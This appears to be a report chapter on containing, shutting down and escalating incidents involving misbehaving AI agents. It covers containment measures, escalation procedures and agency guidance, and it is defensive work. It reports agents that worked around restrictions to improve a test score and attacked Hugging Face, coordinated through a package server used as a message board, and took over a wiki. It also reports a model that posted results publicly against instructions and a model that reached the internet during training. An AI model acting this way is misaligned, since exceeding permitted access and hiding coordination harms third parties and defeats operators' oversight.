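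Okta sells software for managing agents' access, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. The executives were also assessing their own organisations, and may well have been too optimistic. Only 47% were confident that they could identify all the agents in their organisation. Some of those who can revoke access within minutes can presumably do so only for the agents they know about.

Other surveys found similar results. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that 32% of enterprises can automatically detect and contain an agent's out-of-scope action within minutes. In a survey by WanAware, which sells monitoring software, about 90% of IT leaders believed they could find and remove a rogue agent, but only 26% thought they could assess the damage within minutes. IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent* reports these figures without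 the sample size. This gap is what one would expect if companies can shut agents down but can't see much of what they do. Even a company that can find the agent is too slow if it needs hours to stop a leak as fast as the first one at Hugging Face.

Incident records suggest that AI systems often keep running even when someone has the means to stop them. Perez had two language models independently code about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases he kept, nobody stopped the system. In cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores where a stop had been possible, somebody usually had a practical way to intervene but lacked clear authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing. The database relies on public reports, so it probably leaves out many problems that companies stopped early and never announced.

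### Should anyone rely on an off switch?

Supporters of shutdown regard it as the indispensable last resort because other safeguards will sometimes fail, and somebody must then be able to end the harm without first working out what went wrong. "The whole point is you should be able to turn something off," the analyst Ray Wang says in IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, but he adds that this is not easy. Lawmakers in the US Congress have proposed requiring a shutdown capability for the most powerful systems. Perez also wants developers to maintain this capability, at several points in each system, because he expects failures in complex systems to be normal. But he argues that a switch is of little use until somebody has decided who may use it, on what evidence, and when the system may restart.

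Others in the industry think limited permissions and isolation help more than a general shutdown. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, by an executive at the analytics company ThoughtSpot, points out that a large organisation may run thousands of models and agents, so shutting them all down to stop one could do more damage than the incident. It cites tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems because of a configuration error. It argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this, and that knowing which systems an agent could reach and being able to revoke only that access would have helped more. In IT Brew, Jared Phipps of JetStream Security, which sells a product for isolating single agents, compares a general shutdown to closing an entire assembly plant because one machine has a fault.

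These positions are more similar than they sound, because revoking one agent's access is a smaller kind of stop, and the argument is largely about how much to switch off at once. Criticising a kill switch for not preventing an incident is also a little unfair, since its purpose is to end one. Permissions set in advance have the important advantage of working even if nobody notices a problem. However, they require people to foresee what an agent might do, and OpenAI did not foresee that its agents would use a package server as a message board. A company that has the resources for both should have both, and use the large switch rarely.

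In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. According to Perez, Green concluded that such policies make these systems seem legitimate by relying on a check that people cannot actually perform. The overseer may then take the blame for decisions they had no real power to change. Legal scholars call such a person a "liability sponge".

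The evidence on automation bias and routine approvals considerably supports Green's argument. The argument applies directly to the first hospital, which could truthfully tell patients that a human could switch the tool off at any time. Sterz and colleagues accept much of the criticism but consider the research mixed, because operators have caught automated errors in some studies and better design can help them do so. Green's argument is therefore stronger against nominal oversight than against an arrangement like the second hospital's.

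According to Sterz and colleagues, Green's side of the debate wants institutions to produce evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on them to do it. A hospital could gather this evidence before using the tool to rank real patients by running it on old records, adding errors of a known kind, and counting how many the staff notice and correct in the time a real patient could have waited.

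## How is a misbehaving AI system contained, step by step?

Responders can take several measures short of switching an AI system off, each of which removes part of what the system can do. The table lists the main ones, roughly in order of how much useful service they take away.

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | What staff must prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system down | Part of the harm, whatever the cause | Legitimate work slows too | A cap on each kind of action, based on normal use |
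| Require approval | Bad actions that the reviewer recognises | Staff time, and waiting for users | Reviewers, and a screen with the facts they need |
| Remove tools | Every action that needs the tool | One function of the service | Tools that staff can switch off one at a time |
| Revoke credentials | Access to particular systems, even if the agent keeps running | Other programs with the same credentials fail | A list of every key and the programs that use it |
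| Isolate the system | Contact with other machines and the internet | Most of the service | Network boundaries around each group of agents |
| Roll back | Faults that came with the latest version | Recent improvements | A tested earlier version of the model, its instructions and its data |
| Disable the model | All new output from it | Every service that depends on it | A list of running copies, and a fallback service |
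| Lock away the weights | Anyone restarting the model from the developer's stored copies | Research and repairs that need the model | Encrypted storage that no single person can open |

Responders can skip the earlier steps. If an agent is sending passwords to an outside server, they should revoke its credentials or isolate it immediately rather than waste time slowing it down. Isolation can be fairly quick. When the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test in July 2026, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour, according to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*.

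A milder measure makes sense when the evidence is weak. In SC Media's *Stay ahead in the SOC*, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks, which sells incident response tools, recommends reducing an account's privileges while an analyst investigates, because a full quarantine is very disruptive if the alert is wrong. The break-even rule for automatic stops supports this advice, provided the reduced privileges stop the harm.

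Locking away the weights is the least developed of these measures. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), experts ranked a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth among the most important projects in AI security, so somebody still has to build it. The experts had theft in mind, but the same module could keep staff from restarting a dangerous model by mistake. Locking the weights away is better than deleting them, because investigators may need to run the model again to find out what went wrong.

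Most of the measures fail without the preparation in the last column. In May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and five partner agencies issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents, which covers systems in critical settings (CISA, 2026). The agencies want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted by TinyFish.

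### Where the measures come from

The idea of preparing a range of responses for AI models goes back at least to *Deployment Corrections*, a 2023 paper by Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams. They borrowed from incident response in cybersecurity and proposed a toolkit for models that turn out to be dangerous after release. Developers could restrict particular users, limit how often people can use a model and what it can do, or, at the extreme, shut it down completely. They also recommended that developers keep control over access to their models and establish with customers in advance that such restrictions are possible. Neither the restrictions nor a shutdown affects copies that people have downloaded.

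Later work considers AI systems that act on their own. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) calls for emergency protocols for cases where human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) goes further by matching types of response to types of incident.

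Gruetzemacher considers only catastrophic cases, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be extremely costly. He divides these by cause into accidental and adversarial cases. In an accidental case, such as many agents interacting too fast for people to follow, disconnecting the agents from each other ends the problem. He recommends circuit breakers for this, which act automatically and are easy to reset. In an adversarial case, a system deliberately works against its operators and adapts to what they do. He wants people to authorise each step of the response to such a system, and to keep it in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

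He then sets three levels of severity. Class 0 covers anything staff can handle within a single data centre, which includes nearly every measure in the table. Class 1 means shutting down groups of data centres or parts of the network. Class 2 means cutting power and industrial production, and Gruetzemacher accepts that this could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. He would reserve it for cases where humanity is about to lose control permanently.

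A guide from three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, is closer to what a company would use. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published on 16 October 2026, contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guide uses the term "super intelligence" (SI) for what most people call AI because a recent executive order requires federal agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains.

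The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents break their operator's limits by taking significant actions that nobody instructed them to take. Operators should write a policy in advance that matches responses to scenarios, build software to enforce it, and expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. During an incident, the agencies want operators to shut down the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agents reached, and rebuild the compromised environments, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

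Gruetzemacher and the agencies both want operators to prepare ways to stop a system before they need them, and to keep it contained until they have checked that the danger is over. Gruetzemacher wants a damaged circuit breaker to leave the system disconnected. The agencies similarly recommend shutdown policies for monitor outages or tampering, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. OpenAI's Control Room follows the same principle.

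Gruetzemacher and the agencies differ on how much responders must know before they act. Gruetzemacher chooses between a quick automatic stop and careful escalation based on whether the system is acting deliberately, which is often unclear in the first few minutes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked around their restrictions on purpose, but apparently to get a better score in a test. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the two kinds of incident overlap. The agencies' approach is easier to apply because the automatic stop comes first and responders investigate the causes later. Gruetzemacher's distinction is more useful afterwards, when staff have to decide how much proof they need before a restart.

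None of this is based on tests of the schemes themselves. Gruetzemacher argues by analogy with stock market halts, electrical grids and nuclear reactors. He says a response should still work if detection works poorly, but he doesn't show how. His higher classes are thought experiments. The agencies draw on established cybersecurity practice and NIST's experience of testing advanced models, but they report no comparison between organisations that follow the practices and those that don't. They advise operators to score the severity of incidents, but they also list severity scores among the areas for future work. The advice to verify containment before restarting is best supported by events, since OpenAI's quick restart in July ended badly.

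An executive at the security company Mitiga points out in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guide's list of what to monitor covers the model, its supporting software, the machine and the network, but omits the accounts and digital keys through which a deployed agent acts. This gap matters to ordinary companies. Mitiga has a commercial interest in such monitoring, but the criticism seems right, because records of how those accounts and keys are used show what an agent did to other systems. NIST is still considering separate guidance for AI systems that malfunction or get misused, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

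### Evidence, speed and accomplices

Stopping an agent can destroy the evidence of what it did. Ending its process erases its working memory, and rebuilding its machine may erase files that would explain its behaviour. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* lists six things to collect first: the agent's instructions and context, its tools, a log of its actions and decisions, a record of who gave it what authority, its outputs and where they went, and a snapshot of its settings. For developers, the agencies add the model's weights and the commands that safeguards rejected.

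Collecting all this evidence by hand takes time, and the agent can keep doing harm in the meantime. Staff can mostly avoid this problem if other software continuously records the evidence somewhere the agent can't reach. Without such records, they can revoke the agent's access first, leave it paused and then copy its memory. That is unsafe if the agent may control the machine it runs on, because it could undo the pause. In that case, staff should cut the machine off and accept losing some evidence.

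Keeping all of an agent's records can also cause problems, because they may contain customers' private messages that the company has promised to delete. National Law Review advises companies to settle such conflicts before an incident, which is much easier than negotiating with lawyers while an agent is still running.

Responders may also have to act before they know how many agents are involved. If they stop only one, others with the same credentials can continue its work, but if they wait until they have identified the whole group, all of them keep working in the meantime. The agencies' advice to pause similar agents avoids this wait, but it can also interrupt uninvolved agents. Pausing 199 of those for 15 minutes loses about 50 hours of agent work. That would hardly matter in a research laboratory, but in customer service it could leave 199 people waiting for an answer.

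Staff can make the pause smaller if they know what the agents share, such as a model version, a set of instructions, a credential or a message channel. Otherwise they may suspend far more than they need to, as Japan AISI also warns in its framework on observability and controllability.

### Wrong refunds at 14:00

Suppose an online shop has an AI agent that answers customers in its chat window and can issue refunds. Customers ask for five refunds a minute, and normally only one qualifies. The average refund is $50. At 13:58, an employee uploads a new returns policy that accidentally leaves out the 30-day limit. From 14:00, the agent grants all five requests, so it pays out four wrong refunds, or $200, every minute.

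| Time | Signal | Measure | Who takes it | Wrong refunds so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:04 | 21 chat refunds in five minutes; the usual number is five | Limit the agent to one refund a minute | Software | 18 |
| 14:09 | Eight of the last ten refunds break the 30-day limit | Require approval for each refund | Shift supervisor | 24 |
| 14:20 | 53 requests are waiting | Remove the agent's refund tool | Shift supervisor | 31 |
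| 14:22 | The payment log still shows new refunds | Revoke the payment credential | On-call engineer | 32 |
| 14:40 | The policy file changed at 13:58 | Restore the previous file | On-call engineer | 32 |

Approval fails because five requests arrive each minute and the two employees can check only one each. They also let one wrong refund through, even with the purchase date on the screen. Removing the tool does less damage to the service here than requiring approval, because customers no longer wait in the chat for an answer.

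The refunds that continue after 14:20 come from a second agent, which answers emails and reads the same policy. It has been issuing a wrong refund every two minutes, and nobody noticed because the monitor counted only chat refunds. Both agents use the same payment credential, so revoking it stops them both. The Mitiga executive recommends giving each agent its own short-lived credential. With separate credentials, the engineer would have seen immediately which agent was responsible, but she would have had to revoke two credentials instead of one.

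Before restoring the old policy, she saves the faulty file, the agents' instructions and the conversation logs. She doesn't isolate the agents, because neither has tried to contact anything outside its permitted systems. The model hasn't changed, so an older version would make the same mistake with the same file. Disabling the model would stop the chat agent from answering questions about deliveries, which it still does correctly. The shop has no weights to secure, because it rents the model from a developer.

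As a fallback, customers who want a refund fill in a form, and the shop promises an answer by the end of the next working day. Emails about refunds wait in the inbox. By 17:00 the two employees have 533 chat requests left, which would take them about four and a half hours working together.

The wrong refunds cost $1,600, and the shop lets customers keep the money because its agent told them they qualified. Without the alert, the chat agent alone would have lost $12,000 an hour. Revoking the credential automatically at 14:04 would have saved another $700. But capping refunds first is reasonable for this shop, because the same alert could go off after a big sale, when most of the refunds are valid. The cap would then delay some customers for a few minutes until the supervisor had checked, whereas revoking the credential would stop every refund.

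Before restarting the agents, the engineer runs the 100 chat requests from 14:00 to 14:20 through a copy of each agent that has no access to real payments. Each copy must grant the 20 valid requests and refuse the other 80. Because somebody will eventually upload another bad file, she then puts the faulty policy back into the copies and confirms that a new rule in the payment software blocks all 80 wrong refunds. The rule compares each purchase date with the 30-day limit.

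With no errors in 80 requests, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3.7%, at 95% confidence. The payments manager therefore approves a restart at 17:00 with the cap still in place, and staff check one refund in ten for a day before lifting the cap.

### Waymo's freeway ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways on 11 November 2026, after three cars entered an active construction zone and another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo, which is owned by Alphabet, stopped driverless freeway rides in all its markets the same day, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, but it continued to carry passengers on city streets. It had offered freeway rides in only five of its 13 areas, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US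 freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

Waymo had already tried a milder measure, which may have failed. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports that Waymo changed its operating limits to keep cars away from freeway closures, and that three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later, on 9 November. Kelety says three cars entered the construction zone on 5 November. If these are the same three cars and Kelety's date is correct, they entered before the change, so the incident doesn't show whether it worked.

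Waymo paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed freeway rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. The problem then came back. Any tests Waymo ran before the July restart did not establish that its cars could reliably recognise a closed lane. The department now requires the company to demonstrate effective corrections before it lifts the ban.

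A freeway ban is easy to enforce because a car's software can identify the type of road it is on. The ban keeps cars off the roads where the fault is most dangerous, but it doesn't fix the fault. Scripps News describes a CNN analysis from June that found robotaxis ignoring emergency road closures, among hundreds of other alleged incidents. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated. Letting the cars continue on city streets is still defensible. They move more slowly there, and by Waymo's own figures they have 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, so sending all their passengers back to ordinary cars could cause more injuries than it prevents.

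### OpenAI's paused models

OpenAI went through a similar cycle with a model it had designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model did things that the tests before its release had not revealed. In one case, it posted its results on a public website after a user had told it to use only an internal channel. Staff quickly closed the posting, but other people had already copied the method and used it in a series of record-setting entries in a public contest.

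OpenAI paused access to the model and turned its failures into new tests. It found that the model got worse at remembering its instructions over a long session, so it trained the model to remember them better. It also added the monitor that can pause a session, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. Then it recreated some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

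One of those misses was a command that would have tried to end every program the model had permission to end on its machine. It timed out before it ran. Calling this low-severity may be fair given the outcome, but a company deciding whether to restart a system should also consider what would have happened if the command had worked. The replay was also small, and the model didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so a run without misbehaviour might have been luck.

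OpenAI restored limited access and wrote on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. This is encouraging, but it applies only to this deployment, not to the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack that month.

After that attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the other work one job at a time. By 18 August, it required stronger isolation from other systems for any job that runs code written by a model. Higher-risk jobs also needed network controls that still hold if an agent breaks into one job or one supporting service. In addition to its monitoring and the 30-minute pause rule, OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced standing privileges and began using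 its own models to attack these boundaries continuously.

The strictest requirements apply to cybersecurity work and to Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Many of these jobs were still waiting on 18 August, and safety research had priority for moving to the new environments. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs had produced more evidence about how the model behaves.

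Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The conditions are sensible and specific, but they were not sufficient, because a research model reached the internet during training in September.

### Testing whether containment holds

A confirmation message is poor evidence that an agent has stopped. An article in Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical military logistics system in which an operator suspends the AI's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the suspension, but a second agent, to which the first had delegated some work, continues to change shipments through another service. The operator would discover this only from records that neither agent controls, such as the shipping system's logs.

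The agencies recommend rebuilding the system from known clean versions before restarting it, and checking that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. Operators should also confirm that the improved controls would have caught the original incident, for example by replaying it, and should record the risks they are accepting. If the incident happened during training, the repair must not reward the bad behaviour or teach the model to hide it. Rebuilding a server, as OpenAI did in July, does not fix the training.

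Staff can test a stop in advance with a stand-down drill. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes it as a check that an agent told to stand down can no longer reach any system and is no longer doing anything. Organisations should test agents as a team as well as singly, because agents can achieve things together that no test of a single agent would reveal. A company could run the drill like this:

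1. Give a group of agents a harmless task in a copy of the company's systems, with realistic tools and credentials.
2. Order them to stop in the middle of the work, at a time they can't predict.
3. Search the logs of the databases and mail servers they were using for anything they did after the deadline.
4. Try their old credentials, and wait long enough for any scheduled task to run.
5. Repeat the drill, but stop only some of the agents, and see whether the others take over their work.

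Drills with more agents also make rare failures easier to find. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of carrying on after a request to stop, a drill with one agent will expose the problem 1% of the time, and a drill with 50 agents will expose it about 39% of the time. The agents may recognise the drill and behave better than usual, so the forced stop is worth testing separately from the request.

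People also need practice. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system that is failing. O'Reilly's *Practicing Incident Response Readiness (Preparedness)* describes Google's Wheel of Misfortune, an exercise that re-creates the company's past incidents. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but they can't show whether a revoked credential actually stops working.

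The fallback also needs rehearsal. If the online shop had switched off its refund tool for an hour on an ordinary afternoon, it would have learned that two employees could handle only two-fifths of the requests, and it could have trained three more before they were needed.

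## How does a warning reach someone who can act on it?

Every containment measure needs somebody with the authority to order it, and the person who first notices a problem often lacks that authority. Escalation means passing the warning to someone who has the authority. Warnings can get lost at each handover. If everyone who receives a genuine warning has a 90% chance of passing it on, it gets through two handovers 81% of the time but four only 66%.

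### The parts of an escalation procedure

An escalation procedure settles in advance who hears about a problem and what they may do. Severity levels sort problems by how much harm they could do. Each level has triggers, which are events that staff or software can recognise without knowing the cause. Each level also has a named person on call, because when a message goes to a shared inbox, everyone can assume that a colleague is dealing with it. That person has a deadline to respond, and a default action takes effect if nobody answers in time. These deadlines have to be much shorter than the legal deadlines for reporting to the authorities, which are measured in days.

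The online shop whose agents paid out wrong refunds could use a table like this:

| Level | Example of a trigger | Who must respond | Deadline | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One wrong refund | Support team | Next working day | The report goes to the team's manager |
| 2 | Three wrong refunds with the same cause, or four times the usual number of refunds | Shift supervisor | 10 minutes | Software removes the refund tool |
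| 3 | A customer sees another customer's data | On-call engineer | 5 minutes | Software pauses the agent |
| 4 | The agent uses a credential that nobody gave it | On-call engineer and head of security | None | Software revokes all access before it pages anyone |

A serious alert should go directly to someone who can act on it. If it had to pass through four other people first, each with 15 minutes to respond, it could take an hour to reach that person.

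The procedure also has to state who may pause the agent and who may restart it. The shop could let any supervisor pause it, since a mistaken pause does little harm, but require the payments manager and the on-call engineer to agree on a restart. Without these rules, an engineer woken at 3 am has to guess whether they may interrupt a service that brings in money.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

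Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether a set of escalation criteria would pick out the incidents that deserve attention. They based the criteria on AI laws and on rules from fields such as public health, finance and nuclear safety. The aim is to decide whether an incident needs an international response, but a company could ask itself most of the same questions. An assessor works through them in order:

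1. Did an AI system help cause the incident?
2. Is this kind of incident within scope? Existing laws may exclude military uses, for example.
3. Did a model help somebody with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these requires immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, the assessor judges them together.
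5. Has it caused a recognised type of harm, with a severity of at least 4 out of 5?
6. Does containing it require countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems or countries?

The incident then gets one of three classifications. "Escalate" means it needs international coordination, "alert" means other countries should share information or offer help, and "discard" means it needs no international response. The researchers applied the criteria to ten incidents and varied the details to see when the classification would change.

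| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored spies use Claude Code | Escalate | Immediate trigger |
| Grok users create sexualised deepfakes | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| An AI agent platform exposes its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when grouped |
| A coding agent publicly targets a software maintainer | Alert | Below the threshold for escalation |
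| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | AI's role unconfirmed |
| Military use of AI to select targets | Discard | Outside the scope |
| OpenAI allegedly fails to report a dangerous user | Discard | AI did not cause the harm |
| Russian influence campaigns use generative AI | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |
| A Russian network plants disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | Pattern, spread across borders and lasting damage |

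The criteria worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI clearly played a part. Discarding some of the cases is defensible. In the ricin case, for instance, the accused already knew some toxicology, and nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. A legal exclusion ruled out the military case, regardless of how much harm the targeting did.

In a more troubling case, OpenAI's systems had flagged a user's violent conversations, but the company allegedly did not alert the authorities before the user carried out a school shooting. The first criterion is whether AI caused the harm, so the criteria exclude this case, which is about a failure to pass on a warning. A company therefore needs a separate trigger for dangers that it learns about through its AI system but did not create.

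Ten incidents are too few to measure how accurate the criteria are. The researchers also wrote the criteria they applied, and they acknowledge that other assessors might get different results. The exercise is more useful for finding gaps, and the researchers found two that would affect almost any escalation procedure.

### Many small harms, and harms that never stop

An assessor who judges incidents one at a time can miss a very large harm. At the peak of the deepfake incident, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues estimate that a single image might score 2 or 3 for severity, below the threshold of 4, while the whole set would score 4 or 5. The fourth criterion lets the assessor score the whole set. This criterion follows the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to combine incidents that share a root cause.

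Grouping did not completely solve the problem. The researchers report that the deepfakes and the psychological harm both escalated on severity once grouped, although neither reached level 4 in any category of the written scale. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining scores. The researchers therefore seem to have relied on their own judgement that the harm was severe overall, and a duty officer who followed the scale strictly might have discarded both cases.

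Psychological harm is also hard to warn about because it has no clear start or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental health problems such as psychosis or mania. An alarm triggered by harm that is always present would never stop, and people would learn to ignore it, but if such harm doesn't trigger an alarm, nobody hears about it.

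Gomez and colleagues base their remedy on financial regulation. Banks expect some fraud, so they compare losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable. Under their proposal, AI developers would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then set limits for sudden spikes, sustained increases and absolute levels.

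Suppose a chatbot has 10 million weekly users, and a monitor normally flags 7,000 of them as possibly in crisis. The company sets a tolerance of 10% above normal, or 7,700. If a model update pushes the number to 8,400, staff get an alert that week, even if no single conversation looks unusual. A slow increase is easier to miss. If the number grows by 3% a month and the company resets its baseline every month, staff never get an alert, even though the number is 43% higher after a year, which is a good reason to set an absolute limit as well.

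A tolerance also treats the starting level as normal, so somebody still has to decide whether 7,000 is acceptable. The number alone doesn't settle this, because some of those people would be unwell without the chatbot. Developers also don't yet have the data for comparisons. Anthropic has studied how often its model's conversations could undermine users' ability to think and act for themselves, which partly overlaps with what OpenAI measures. Anthropic found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. A tolerance needs a continuous count, but both companies' figures come from one-off studies.

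The researchers found two other weaknesses in existing rules. Many triggers require confirmed harm, which a developer may never see because it happens outside its systems. Other triggers, such as "serious harm to a person's health", are hard to apply because an engineer can't measure them. DORA's thresholds are a better model for a company writing its own table. They include an incident affecting more than 10% of users or lasting more than 24 hours, and staff can check both within minutes.

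### OpenAI's misalignment protocol

In August 2026, OpenAI announced an escalation protocol for misalignment, meaning model behaviour that its developers did not intend. The protocol extends OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* from May 2026, which already provided for reports from monitors and employees, a severity rating and notification of the right teams. OpenAI therefore had a written escalation procedure the month its staff first saw agents using the message board. The company explains that this kind of behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

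OpenAI does not tie each part of the new protocol to a particular failure, but its account of the Hugging Face incident suggests these matches:

| Part of the protocol | What it will settle | Failure it could fix |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Which behaviours staff must escalate, such as getting around limits or unauthorised coordination between agents | On-call staff found the message board in June and let the run continue |
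| Triage | Where alerts from monitors and reports from employees go | The leaders of the response did not hear about the board seen in May |
| Team ownership | Which safety, security and other teams must take part | Responders treated the July outage as a compromised server |
| Decision rights | Who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | Evaluations resumed on 7 July with the cause still in place |

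The triggers may be the most valuable part of the protocol, because they would make coordination between agents a reason to escalate even when hacking is part of the assigned task. But OpenAI was still developing the severity levels when it announced the protocol, and it did not specify in the announcement who has the authority to make each decision.

There appear to be no published results on whether the protocol works. The closest evidence is the September incident, when the alert reached a person quickly but staff were unsure whether the run should stop. OpenAI was more careful about restarting than in July. It says it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, compared with two days for the evaluations in July. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will assess the company's monitoring. That could provide outside evidence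 of whether the right alerts go out, though not necessarily of what people do with them.

Since September, OpenAI has also had a process for deciding which incidents to make public. Any employee can flag an incident, and technical staff decide whether to publish it, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* gives the deadlines as six business days for cases that are ready to publish and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. The process is far too slow to stop an incident, but it gives staff somewhere to send a warning that fits no other category.

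In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew but did not disclose it. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports OpenAI's later explanation that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Under the fourth criterion of Gomez and colleagues, however, resemblance to earlier incidents is a reason to investigate more closely.

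Staff also need a second route for when the first decision seems wrong. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI asks employees to raise safety concerns that nobody is addressing. It also asks those who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and informed debate. This test is fair for most workplace disputes, but the people who let the June run continue may well have met it. An employee who sees new evidence of danger should be able to escalate it without first judging anyone's intentions.

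### When the model belongs to another company

Many companies deploy products built on a model they rent from a developer. These deployers hear from customers but usually can't inspect or change the model, while the developer can change it but often can't see what happens to the customers. Gomez and colleagues add that developers see most of the early signs of danger and have the least incentive to report them.

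Imagine that a model update causes chatbots to misstate the dose of one drug. Ten pharmacy chains use the model. Each gets three complaints in a week and files them as minor, and the developer hears nothing because the chains keep their conversations private. There are 30 cases with one cause, but nobody can count them unless the chains report them to the developer. Several contacts therefore need to be in place beforehand:

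- Customers must be able to reach a person at the deployer who can pause the product.
- The deployer must be able to reach someone at the developer, at any hour, who can restrict the model or restore an earlier version.
- The developer must be able to reach an on-call contact at every deployer, so that a fault found at one pharmacy chain leads to a warning for the other nine.
- Outsiders must be able to find out whose agent is harming them. Hugging Face did not know in July, and nobody has identified who ran the coding agent that targeted the software maintainer.

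OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes developers and deployers from inference providers, which host and run models. A deployer that rents a model through an inference provider may have no direct contact with the developer, so the provider has to pass warnings between them.

OpenAI has built part of this connection. Its guide for companies that build on its models, *Misalignment monitoring*, describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. A company can have alerts sent to its own software. Each alert contains only an identification number, which the software uses to fetch the details and find the affected work. After a stop, the company should halt further actions, keep the records, avoid automatically retrying the work, and have a responsible person check what the agent has already changed.

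The system does not cover every way of connecting to OpenAI's models, and for some connections it sends alerts but can't stop the agent. The alert may give no reason, particularly if the customer has chosen not to let OpenAI keep its data. A note that the request is "paused" does not confirm that the agent has stopped. An alert sent to a database overnight also won't reach anyone who can act on it unless the deployer has set it up to page someone.

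Deployers and users also need a way to warn the developer. Sidhu and colleagues compared the public safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that six of them clearly described channels for reporting problems. Only four clearly described a way for employees to escalate concerns or blow the whistle. Some developers may have channels that their frameworks don't mention, but deployers can't use channels they don't know about.

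Sidhu and colleagues consider it unsettled how developers, cloud providers and deployers should divide monitoring when each sees only some of the signs, and whether they should all sort incidents by the same standard. Without a shared standard, a pharmacy may rate an incident as severe while the developer rates it as minor. Sharing more conversations would help developers find faults, but it would also expose private information about patients. A pharmacy that had to find the cause of the wrong doses before reporting them might never report them. The reporting template that Sidhu and colleagues propose avoids this common cause of delay, because senders need to include only what they can reasonably know in the first report and can mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown.

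### How low should the threshold be?

Collecting so many small warnings could swamp the people who have to make decisions. The financial cost of reviewing them is modest. If a lower threshold brings in 40 more reports a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, the extra work is ten hours a week, or $52,000 a year at $100 an hour. Preventing one $1 million incident would cover that cost for 19 years.

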